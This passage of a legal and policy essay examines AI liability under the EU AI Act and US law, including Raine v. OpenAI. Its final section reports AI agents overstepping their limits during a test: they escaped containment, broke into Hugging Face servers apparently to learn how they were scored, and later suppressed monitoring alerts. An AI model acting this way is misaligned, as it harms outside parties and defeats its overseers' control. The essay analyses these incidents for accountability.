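The original provider does not have to cooperate, however, if it has clearly stated that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. This is partly fair, because a company that has honestly told customers not to use its chatbot for hiring should not have to help those who ignore it. But those customers and the applicants they judge have the greatest need to know how the chatbot fails. Avoiding the duty to cooperate gives a provider one reason to write a clear exclusion, and the draft guidelines give it another.

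Suppliers of models have a separate duty when another company uses their model to build a high-risk system. The two must agree in writing on the information, access and other help that the company needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose model. It is hard to see how written agreements will work for a model that thousands of companies have downloaded without contacting the developer.

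### An employer that screens CVs

Suppose a company trains a general-purpose language model. A small firm uses the model to build a product that ranks job applicants by their CVs, and an employer buys it. The firm has made a new system for a use on the high-risk list, so it is the system's provider from the start. Once the high-risk rules apply, the duties will be divided as follows.

| Party | Role under the Act | Main duties |
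|---|---|---|
| Model company | Provider of a general-purpose model | Document the model, inform the CV firm about it, and agree in writing on any further help. Test for and reduce systemic risks if the model is powerful enough. |
| CV firm | Provider of a high-risk system | Analyse the risks of ranking applicants, check the data, test the product, write instructions, make human oversight possible, assess compliance before selling it, and monitor it afterwards. |
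| Employer | Deployer of a high-risk system | Follow the instructions, assign competent staff to oversee the system, keep its logs, report serious problems, and tell workers and applicants about it. |

Suppose the product ranks people lower if they studied abroad. The model company may never have tested for this. The Act would require the CV firm to look for such problems, and it can find this one by changing the university on a thousand sample CVs and comparing the rankings. The employer may notice that nobody with a foreign degree gets an interview. The law also makes the employer answerable to rejected applicants, who can ask it to explain the system's role in the decision. The employer will need the CV firm's help to give a good answer.

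Now suppose that instead of buying the product, the employer uploads the CVs to a general chatbot and instructs it to rank the applicants. If the chatbot's provider has clearly excluded hiring in all its materials, the employer has changed the intended purpose and becomes the provider of a high-risk system. It then has the CV firm's duties as well as its own, and the company that made the chatbot does not have to help. A human resources department is unlikely to have the skill to carry out these duties properly.

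If the chatbot's provider instead advertised it for any office task and excluded no uses, then under the draft guidelines the chatbot was already high-risk when the employer bought it. The provider therefore has the heavier duties, and the employer is only a deployer.

DLA Piper, another law firm, disagrees. It argues that the customer defines the intended purpose of a multi-purpose tool by deciding on its specific use, and may therefore take on a provider's duties. That seems hard to reconcile with Article 3(12), which refers to the provider's intention. But because lawyers disagree, an employer would be unwise to assume that the chatbot's maker is responsible. The Commission plans separate guidelines on Article 25, which could settle the question.

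### Research and testing before release

The Act contains two exemptions for research and development. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service, but not testing in real-world conditions.

These exemptions let a university study a dangerous model without complying with rules for products. It is less clear how they apply to a company developing a general-purpose model. The Act defines real-world testing as testing a system *for its intended purpose* outside a laboratory or simulation, so this definition, too, relies on a purpose that the model may not have. Providers of the most powerful models must also address systemic risks that arise from development as well as from release and use. Under the Commission's guidelines,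 that duty covers the model's whole life from the start of its main training run, which is hard to reconcile with an exemption for everything before release.

Companies and researchers have asked for clearer guidance on both exemptions, especially for product development and medical research done before human trials, according to EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*.

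### A ban that reaches foreseeable results

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. One change bans AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban applies to any system intended for this, such as a "nudification" app. It also applies to other systems if two conditions are met:

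- Producing such material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result of how the system works, without significant technical changes.
- The provider has not put reasonable and adequate safeguards in place to prevent it and to correct misuse.

Of the Act's rules, this ban deals most clearly with a provider that says it never intended a use. The provider cannot rely on its stated purpose if it is widely known what people will do with its image generator. But the ban does not require it to prevent every misuse. Safeguards could include removing some pictures from the training data, training the model to refuse certain requests, and filtering its output. Which safeguards are reasonable depends on the system and how the provider released it. For example, a company that hosts its model could follow up reports of misuse.

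A deployer breaks the ban only if it uses a system for the purpose of making such material. A designer who uses a poorly protected image generator for lawful work does not break it, although the generator's provider may.

Legislators could write such a rule because it addressed one specific harm that they had already seen happen. Applying the same approach to every foreseeable harm from a language model would be much harder, because which safeguards against a bad summary are "reasonable and adequate" depends on who is reading it.

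### Which duties apply now

The Digital Omnibus also postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems. The standards that companies need in order to comply were late, and many countries were late in setting up the authorities that will supervise those companies.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of new general-purpose models |
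| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties, and rules on telling people when they are dealing with AI |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties on providers of general-purpose models released before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses, such as hiring, exams and credit |
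| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

Article 25 is among the postponed rules, so the CV firm and the employer in the hiring example will not have their main duties until December 2027. The model company already has its main duties. After the deadline, the CV firm can keep selling a product that was already lawfully on the market without meeting the new requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. A firm that updates its product every few months will probably lose this protection quickly.

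The National Law Review warns companies against treating the amendment as a general pause. Other laws still apply to AI, including those on medical devices, data protection and discrimination.

### The first months of enforcement

The Commission can now demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, test their models and order them to make changes. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the maximum fine at 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit for a large developer.

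The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained these powers. The requests went to dozens of companies after several incidents in which AI models had broken into outside systems, according to Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026). Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that they covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Providers of models with systemic risk also received questions about their extra duties, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

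On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told journalists that providers should "get their house in order". He added that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A recall would be much more effective for a hosted chatbot than for an open-weight model.

These are strong powers, but the Commission has few people to use them. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The Commission has sought outside help by opening channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and one for companies that build on other companies' models. The CV firm could use the last channel if the model company refused to answer its questions.

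National authorities will supervise the CV firm and the employer, while the AI Office supervises systems that a provider builds on its own model, such as ChatGPT. Each member state was supposed to name a contact point by August 2025, but only eight had done so by March 2026, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

### Compensation for people who are harmed

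Fines go to public budgets, so a rejected applicant or an injured patient gets nothing from them. In 2022 the Commission proposed two directives to help such people in different ways, but only one became law.

The proposal that failed, the AI Liability Directive, would have covered claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In some cases, courts could have presumed that a company's fault had caused the AI system's output, so the victim would not have had to prove what happened inside the model. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Each country's own law therefore still governs claims based on fault.

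The revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they were not careless, and it explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. The manufacturer of a defective component can be liable too, which may include the developer of a model inside someone else's product. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside a commercial activity.

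Intended purpose matters much less under the Product Liability Directive than under the AI Act. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider its reasonably foreseeable use. A developer cannot avoid this test by leaving its model's purpose vague. It is now clearly foreseeable that clinics will use chatbots to shorten patients' notes, so a patient might have a claim if a chatbot leaves out an allergy and the patient then has an allergic reaction.

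The developer could argue in its defence that the fault lay in the design of the clinic's software and not in the model. It could also argue that, when it released the model, scientific knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect, though countries may limit that defence. This second defence would not cover a fault like leaving out details, which developers already know about, even if they did not know where someone would use the model.

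If both the developer and the software company are liable, the patient can claim full compensation from either, and the two then divide the cost between themselves. The patient therefore doesn't have to work out which company's changes caused the error, which Wang and colleagues expect to be difficult with adapted models. Courts can also order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume that a product was defective or that the defect caused the harm when technical complexity makes this excessively hard to prove.

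The directive has two large gaps, however. It does not count information on its own as a product, so a court may have to decide whether a wrong summary is a software defect or merely bad information. It also covers only death, injury, damaged property and lost data, not discrimination or purely financial loss. The applicant who lost a job because of a biased ranking would have to sue under other laws, most likely against the employer. The withdrawn directive would have helped that applicant more.

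### Critics and defenders

*Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, argues that real supply chains are often far more complex and changeable than the fixed roles in the AI Act. One company may train a model, another adapt it, a third build it into software and a fourth connect the software to its own records. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) adds that a system's risk level can change as people modify it or find new uses for it, so regulators need to consider its whole life.

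Some developers object that the rules for models go too far. Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025, saying it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. People who agree with Howard would prefer to regulate uses such as hiring rather than the models themselves.

Defenders of the scheme can argue that it makes both model providers and those who choose the uses responsible. The signatories of the Code accept that model providers have a "particular role and responsibility" because so many other products depend on their models, and the companies that build those products need information that only the provider has. Article 25 puts the duties of a high-risk system's provider on whoever chooses a high-risk use. Maria Basso of the World Economic Forum has said that it is hard to draw a single clear line of responsibility for AI, and that technology companies, the organisations that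 use their products and governments have to share it.

This is a good defence of the Act as legislators wrote it, but only part of the Act will apply for the next year. Because of the postponement, a firm that sells software for rejecting job applicants will have fewer duties under the Act until December 2027 than the company whose model it uses, which is almost the opposite of what Howard wanted.

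## Unintended use as a defence: Raine v. OpenAI

European Union legislation treats software as a product and requires courts to consider how people can be expected to use it. American courts have to work out both points from older law, mostly state law. *Raine v. OpenAI*, a California case, raises both directly, because OpenAI has argued that a teenager used ChatGPT in ways the company neither intended nor could foresee.

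Adam Raine, a 16-year-old high school student, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death.

### The family's claims

Adam began using ChatGPT as a study aid in September 2024, according to the law firm Tyson & Mendes. The Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT pulled teen into a ‘dark and hopeless place’* (2025) reports that he also asked it about his interests, including music, Brazilian jiu-jitsu and Japanese comics. He later told it about suicidal thoughts.

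His parents allege that ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, encouraged him, gave him information about methods, and talked him out of something that might have alerted his family. Their original *Complaint* also alleges that OpenAI's automated systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, yet the conversations continued. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI already had technology to block requests for copyrighted material and that, according to the family, it chose not to block conversations about self-harm in the same way. The family's lawyers intend to prove that OpenAI rushed the chatbot to market for profit, Arshad (2025) reports in *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*.

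The family's *First Amended Complaint* contains seven claims. Two are for strict liability, one over ChatGPT's design and the other over its lack of warnings. Under strict liability, a company pays for harm from a defective product even if it was careful. Two negligence claims cover the same issues but require the family to show that OpenAI was careless. The other three are a claim under California's unfair competition law, a wrongful death claim for the parents' own loss, and a survival claim, which lets them pursue claims that Adam could have brought himself.

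### OpenAI's answer

In its court reply of 25 November 2025, OpenAI listed "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT as possible causes of Adam's death, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations*. The company pointed out that people under 18 need a parent's permission to use ChatGPT, and that its rules prohibit using it for suicide or self-harm, or bypassing its safety measures. Under its terms, users must also not treat the output as "a substitute for professional advice", according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI defends ChatGPT amid lawsuits over mental health harms*.

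OpenAI also argued that a full reading of the chats shows the death "was not caused by ChatGPT". According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company's lawyers said ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. They said he had told ChatGPT that he had had recurring suicidal thoughts and other risk factors for several years before using it, and that in his last weeks he had repeatedly asked people for help and they had ignored him. The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* adds that, in OpenAI's account, he repeatedly disguised his intentions to get past the warnings.

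OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) expressed sympathy for the family but said that the original complaint quoted selected parts of the chats, which needed more context. OpenAI gave the court the transcripts under seal so that the public could not read them. It later added that the family had decided to keep only some of them sealed.

The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing". He said OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

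Both sides are describing the same conversations, and ChatGPT could well have recommended a helpline to Adam many times and also encouraged him at other times. The number of referrals alone therefore doesn't settle whether the safeguards worked. It also helps the family's case, because ChatGPT could hardly have referred Adam to crisis resources so often without some sign in the conversations that he was in danger.

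### Design, warnings and misuse in American law

California courts have two tests for a defective design. Under the first, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when someone uses it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. Under the second, a design is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits. Once the injured person shows that the design caused the harm, the company must prove that the benefits were greater. The jury can consider whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost, and whether it would have made the product worse in other ways.

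One alternative design for ChatGPT would end a conversation when a user repeatedly mentions suicide. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Sued By Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, a member of OpenAI's safety team told The New York Times that the company had deliberately trained ChatGPT to continue such conversations while directing users to helplines, because users find being cut off jarring. This is a serious argument, since a person who has just confided in a chatbot might take sudden silence as rejection. But a chatbot can keep talking to someone while consistently refusing to discuss methods, and OpenAI could also have offered to alert parents, as it did after the family sued.

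A company also has to warn people about dangers it knew about, or could have known about from the best scientific knowledge available when it sold the product. A general statement that ChatGPT does not replace professional advice is some warning, but it doesn't tell a parent what might go wrong. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged in a blog post that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. That information would have been much more useful to parents, so the date OpenAI first knew it, or should have known it, could be important.

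In California, misuse is a complete defence to strict liability only if the company proves that the misuse was so extraordinary that the company could not reasonably have foreseen it, and that the misuse should therefore count as the only cause of the harm. This is close to the engineers' distinction between foreseeable misuse and abuse. If the misuse was foreseeable, the jury can still reduce the compensation according to the share of fault it assigns to the user or others.

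OpenAI's argument about Adam's earlier risk factors concerns causation and does not depend on misuse. In California, a defect has to be a substantial factor in causing a harm, but not the only one, so a history of suicidal thoughts would not by itself defeat the family's case. The family still has to show that ChatGPT made a real difference, which may be the hardest part to prove about someone who was already at risk.

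Courts have also been reluctant to make people responsible for preventing a suicide. In 1988, California's Supreme Court decided that pastors who had counselled a suicidal young man had no legal duty to refer him to a psychiatrist. OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT did more than the law required of those pastors. The comparison is weaker for the design claims, because the pastors had not manufactured anything, and the Raines complain more about what the product did than about a failure to rescue their son.

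### What ChatGPT was for

"Unintended use" implies an intended one, but OpenAI sold ChatGPT without a particular purpose. The Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns for changes to such products, writes in its *Litigation Case Study* that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as a general-purpose chatbot, whereas the makers of Character.AI marketed their product as entertainment. If a student starts with homework, moves on to music and then says that he feels hopeless, it is not obvious that he has stopped using a general-purpose chatbot as intended.

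OpenAI stated what people must not do, so readers can check how far it forbade the conduct it complains about and how far it expected that conduct.

| Conduct | OpenAI's rules | Signs that OpenAI expected it |
|---|---|---|
| A teenager uses ChatGPT without a parent's permission | Forbidden | It gave its app age ratings of 12+ and 13+. |
| A user talks about suicidal thoughts | Not clearly forbidden | It trained ChatGPT to respond and to suggest helplines. |
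| A user seeks help with self-harm | Forbidden | It wrote a rule against it. |
| A user gets round the safeguards | Forbidden | It wrote a rule against it. |

All of this could be unintended and still look foreseeable. A company that forbids a use has shown that it thought of it, so OpenAI's terms of use support its claim that the use was unintended but undermine its claim that the use was unforeseeable.

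The terms have other weaknesses as a defence. In California, someone under 18 can usually cancel a contract, and Adam's parents are claiming partly for their own loss. A related case concerns whether ChatGPT contributed to a man's killing of his mother. She was not talking to ChatGPT, so it is hard to see how the terms he accepted could count against her.

People's reliance on chatbots for emotional support was also known before Adam opened his account. In August 2024, OpenAI published a system card for GPT-4o with a section on emotional reliance. The section described testers who spoke to the model as if they had formed a bond with it, and OpenAI said it would study the matter further.

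On the other hand, OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that people had begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier, and that this had not been a main focus. That is some evidence that the company did not foresee the *scale* of such use when it released GPT-4o. It supports OpenAI's defence less for conversations in early 2025, because OpenAI was hosting them and could change the model at any time.

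Several American states have since centred their own cases on OpenAI's marketing. Florida sued in June 2026, in what Rinkerman (2026) calls the first such lawsuit by a state. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) begins by disputing a statement that OpenAI made to parents. Eight more states sued on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the eight mainly accuse the company of claiming, especially to parents, that its products were safe when they were harmful. The states also object to its describing ChatGPT as "trustworthy and reliable".

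The states' approach largely avoids the misuse defence, because whether a statement about safety is false does not depend on how a particular customer used the product. But OpenAI introduced parental controls only after Adam's death, so in the Raines' case its current statements about them are not evidence of what his parents could have read in 2024.

Another Florida case concerns a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that might have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The strength of that argument depends largely on how specific the foreseen event has to be. OpenAI may have had no reason to expect a shooting at that university on that day, but like Thompson's oil executive, it could expect that a few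 of its hundreds of millions of users would be planning violence. Adam's family can point to something more specific, because OpenAI's systems had repeatedly flagged his messages.

### Whether a chatbot is a product

Strict liability applies only to products, which American courts have traditionally taken to mean physical objects. In 1991, a federal appeals court rejected claims by two people who had become seriously ill after relying on a book about wild mushrooms. The court treated the book's paper and binding as a product, but not the ideas in it. If a court treats a chatbot's answers like the text of that book, the Raines would have to rely on their other claims.

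*Garcia v. Character Technologies* was the first test of this for a chatbot. Megan Garcia sued the company, its two founders and Google in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. He had become attached to a character on the company's service, Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional people.

In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal district court in Orlando, Florida, let most of the claims proceed. She ruled that Character.AI was a product for the purposes of Garcia's claims about defects in the app, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, but not for those about the ideas or expressions in the conversations.

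This distinction helps families, but it is hard to apply to a language model. An age check is clearly part of an app's design, while the wording of one reply looks more like expression. Much of the Raines' case falls between the two. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to agree with people and encourage them to depend on it, and this design is visible only in what the model writes. OpenAI chose the training without choosing the sentences it would produce, as in Hilbert's comparison with a many-sided die. A court could reasonably treat a tendency produced by training as a feature of the design, even if each resulting sentence looks like expression.

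Conway ruled early in the case, when she had to assume that Garcia's factual claims were true, and other courts do not have to follow her ruling. Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families in January 2026, so no jury considered the case and no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

### Free speech and Section 230

Character Technologies also argued in its motion to dismiss that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, prohibits this kind of liability for media and technology companies. The lecture slides *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) summarise the motion. Courts had accepted similar arguments before. In 1988, for example, a California appeals court rejected a claim by parents who blamed a rock song for their son's suicide.

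Conway was not prepared to treat the chatbot's output as speech at that stage, because the company had not explained to her satisfaction why words strung together by a language model should count. She let the company argue on behalf of its users' right to receive speech, and left open whether the output was speech. The argument may well come up again in another court, since people plainly read a chatbot's answers for their meaning. But even if the answers are speech, that would not obviously protect a decision to leave out an age check.

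In its answer to the Raines, OpenAI raised another possible protection, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. Section 230 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that comes from *another* information content provider. If someone posts a libel on a social network, for example, the victim can usually sue the person who wrote it but not the network.

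ChatGPT writes its own replies, so it is hard to argue that someone else provided them. OpenAI could argue that the model learned from other people's text and that users' questions shape its answers. But Section 230 defines an information content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information, which seems to include a company whose model composes it. At a 2023 Supreme Court hearing, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 would not protect AI-generated material, though his remark was not a ruling.

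The *Garcia* decision did not address Section 230, because Character Technologies did not rely on it in its motion. Families can also try to avoid Section 230 by suing over a product's design. In 2021, a federal appeals court let parents sue Snap over a feature that displayed a user's speed and had allegedly encouraged their sons to drive dangerously. Snap had made the feature itself, and the claim did not depend on anything another user had posted.

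### Where the cases stand

On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy combined the Raines' case with 11 others for joint management. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) notes that OpenAI supported this and Matthew Raine opposed it. Murphy also suspended the cases until a judge was appointed to manage them. Until then, neither side could pursue challenges to the legal basis of the claims.

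The lawyers who asked for coordination expected OpenAI to raise the same defences in each case, so a ruling on foreseeable misuse could affect all the cases. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) describes a shift from isolated complaints to large-scale product litigation. However, some of the plaintiffs are adults who survived and allege that ChatGPT reinforced their delusions, so OpenAI's point about parental permission would not apply to them.

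A separate lawsuit, brought by the estate of the man who killed his mother and then himself, is going ahead in federal court. On 13 April, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause it, finding "substantial doubt" that the state proceedings would resolve every issue, the Daily Journal (2026) reports.

The coordinated cases were still in dispute on 1 December 2026, when KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described families waiting to learn whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible. More than a year after OpenAI called Adam's use unforeseeable, that argument remains untested in court.

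One of the other families' complaints criticizes OpenAI's general approach as well as ChatGPT's design. According to the Tech Justice Law Project, which represents several of the families, it accuses the company of releasing powerful products to the public and "learning from what happens". OpenAI would call this iterative deployment and consider it part of taking care. But the policy is in tension with a claim that a use was unforeseeable, because a company that releases a product partly to discover its uses expects to find some it did not plan.

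### Writing down a foreseeable misuse

A company that writes down a foreseeable misuse creates evidence that it foresaw the harm. The Raines have already used OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave, in this way in their amended complaint. According to Particle.news' *Family’s Amended Suit Says OpenAI Weakened ChatGPT Self-Harm Rules Before Teen’s Death*, the family cites a May 2024 version that told the assistant not to quit conversations about suicidal thoughts, and a February 2025 version that described self-harm as a "risky situation" needing extra care. They present the changes as evidence of intentional misconduct.

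OpenAI did not have to publish these rules. A lawyer at a rival company might conclude that it is safer to say less, for example by publishing a model card that describes only benefits and prohibitions. It is difficult to find out how often this happens, because the omitted material would never have been written.

Staying silent about misuse gives a company only limited protection, however. Courts ask what a company could reasonably have foreseen, so it gains little by leaving an obvious misuse off its list. The family's lawyers can also demand internal documents before a trial, and a company that hosts its model has records of how people used it. The flags on Adam's messages would have existed even if OpenAI had never mentioned self-harm in public.

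A written list can also help the company that made it. In a negligence case, it can show that the company looked for dangers and took reasonable steps against them, though a warning counts only if the company gave it. It also helps the company justify its design under the test that weighs risks against benefits. OpenAI's best answer on ending conversations is that its staff considered the choice and had a reason for it, which it could prove most easily with a document from the time.

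A company is in the worst position if it recorded a danger and then did nothing. California juries can award punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, when a company consciously disregarded people's safety, and a memo describing the danger makes that much easier to prove. This seems fair when the company could have acted, but if it does not know how to fix the problem, or the remedy is very expensive, its staff may prefer not to investigate. Customers and parents most need to hear about these faults because they have to guard against them themselves.

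American law has faced a similar problem with repairs. If a company makes its product safer after an accident, the injured person could present the change as an admission that the old design was bad. Federal courts generally do not allow this, partly to avoid discouraging improvements. California's Supreme Court decided in 1974 that the state's version of the rule does not apply to strict liability. The court thought a manufacturer selling to the public was unlikely to leave a product dangerous, and risk many more lawsuits, just to keep evidence of a repair out of one case.

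That reasoning applies fairly well to precautions. A developer with hundreds of millions of users has good reason to reduce a danger it has identified, whatever it has put in writing. It applies less well to candour, because a company can make an improvement without publishing the reason. Liability therefore probably encourages developers to study foreseeable misuse and act on it, but also gives them a reason to keep their findings private.

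Requiring every developer to publish such a list would weaken that reason. The FDA expects pump manufacturers to consider predictable misuse, so a claimant proves little by showing that one of them did. If all AI developers had to list the misuses they could foresee, a family's lawyers would gain little by showing that self-harm was on the list. They would have to focus on what the developer did about it.

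## Harm before any release: the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's defence against the Raines depends on what a user did with its product. In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents broke into another company's computers during an internal test. OpenAI had not released the models, so it had no customer or user to blame.

### An attack during a test

OpenAI was testing how well some experimental models could carry out cyberattacks. The agents running on those models should have stayed inside its research environment, but over about two and a half days hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, the website where developers share models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents had been communicating when they should have been isolated, and that about 700 joined the attack, apparently to learn how OpenAI was scoring them (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior,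 reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). OpenAI's technical report said the agents had run their code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and gained full control of at least one, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

KQED reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected it with the test. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July. Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, called the intrusion the first cyberattack "conceived, designed, and executed by AI".

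This case is simpler than the earlier ones in one respect, because OpenAI knew what its models were for in this test. It chose the task and told them to hack, though not to break into another company. It failed to predict or prepare for how they would carry out the task.

Testing is usually the safe part of developing a product. A manufacturer can run an infusion pump into a beaker for a month without endangering any patients. Van de Poel's conditions for experimental technology therefore favour laboratory tests before wider use, and the EU's AI Act exempts most testing before release. But an agent that can attack computers could harm outsiders while it is still in the laboratory, so its developer has to protect them long before it has a product.

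### Two lawsuits

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that the suit relies on California's computer crime law, which forbids knowingly accessing other people's computer systems, or causing others to access them, without permission. LASST also accuses OpenAI of taking or using data and introducing a "computer contaminant". According to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, LASST alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control without proper safeguards. Constantin's *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (2026) reports that LASST wants the court to stop the agents from hacking again.

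The word "knowingly" could be a problem for LASST. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack, so it could argue that it did not knowingly access anything. LASST could answer that a company that knows its agents are out of its control and lets them keep running has knowingly caused whatever they do next. Proving that knowledge would be harder than proving carelessness. LASST also doesn't own the computers that the agents broke into, so it may have to persuade the court that it is entitled to sue.

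California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two laws. Public nuisance law lets the state act against something that endangers the community. The unfair competition law, which the Raines also use, forbids unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI knew its models could behave unpredictably and take "destructive, deceptive, and adversarial actions" to complete a task. OpenAI puts safeguards in the models it releases, but according to the complaint it deliberately omits or removes them for experiments. In the weeks before the attack, it allegedly ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI deceived the public by meanwhile giving assurances that it tested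 its models in secure environments under constant oversight.

Knowledge matters for the nuisance claim too. In 2017, a California appeals court upheld a ruling that paint companies had to help pay for removing lead paint from older houses, because they had promoted it for indoor use while knowing it was hazardous. Bonta has to show that OpenAI had similar knowledge of the hazards of its tests.

He also needs to show that the danger continues, because the claim is meant to end it. The complaint therefore describes other incidents, including attacks on foreign government databases of health information and on OpenAI's own systems. It adds that OpenAI recently admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That figure does not show how serious each incident was. No court has yet ruled on any of these allegations.

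| | LASST | California |
|---|---|---|
| What OpenAI allegedly knew | Hundreds of its agents were out of control. | Its models were dangerous and unpredictable, and its testing environment was flawed. |
| Duty it allegedly breached | Not to access other people's computers without permission | Not to endanger the public, and not to mislead people about its precautions |
| What the claimant wants | An order to prevent further hacking | An order to change OpenAI's practices, civil penalties, and the profits from those practices |

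Neither remedy would directly compensate Hugging Face. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to help build cyber defences, and for the details of the attack so that others could study it, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. The second request is for what Kiener calls answerability, and OpenAI could meet it without admitting fault.

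### How OpenAI responded

OpenAI called LASST's suit "completely without merit". Its spokesman Drew Pusateri said California seemed to be singling the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He said OpenAI had since published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from the company's instructions or goals.

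OpenAI also conceded in its technical report that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. It paused some of its work on models and delayed the release of its Astra model.

OpenAI describes more specific changes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The company has also adopted safety cases, similar to the structured arguments that pump manufacturers can give the FDA.

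OpenAI can take all of these precautions without knowing what customers will do with a model. They therefore show what care requires before the uses are known better than most of the general principles that philosophers and professional societies have proposed. But OpenAI made some of these changes only after further trouble. From 20 September to 1 October, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access.

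Bonta has also used two of OpenAI's disclosures against it, much as the Raines cited its published rules. In October, the company reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. A month later, it published research in which more capable models were harder to supervise.

Bonta, however, complains that OpenAI has disclosed too little. He says it answered his subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. This complaint is stronger than a similar one about a model card would be, because a subpoena is a legal demand and OpenAI cannot withhold information just because it considers disclosure too risky.

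### Blaming the machine

Some people thought the companies' description of the attack shifted the blame. Johannes Klingebiel, a researcher at a Bavarian media lab, says in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that talk of AI "going rogue" suggests that "it's not us to blame, it's the model".

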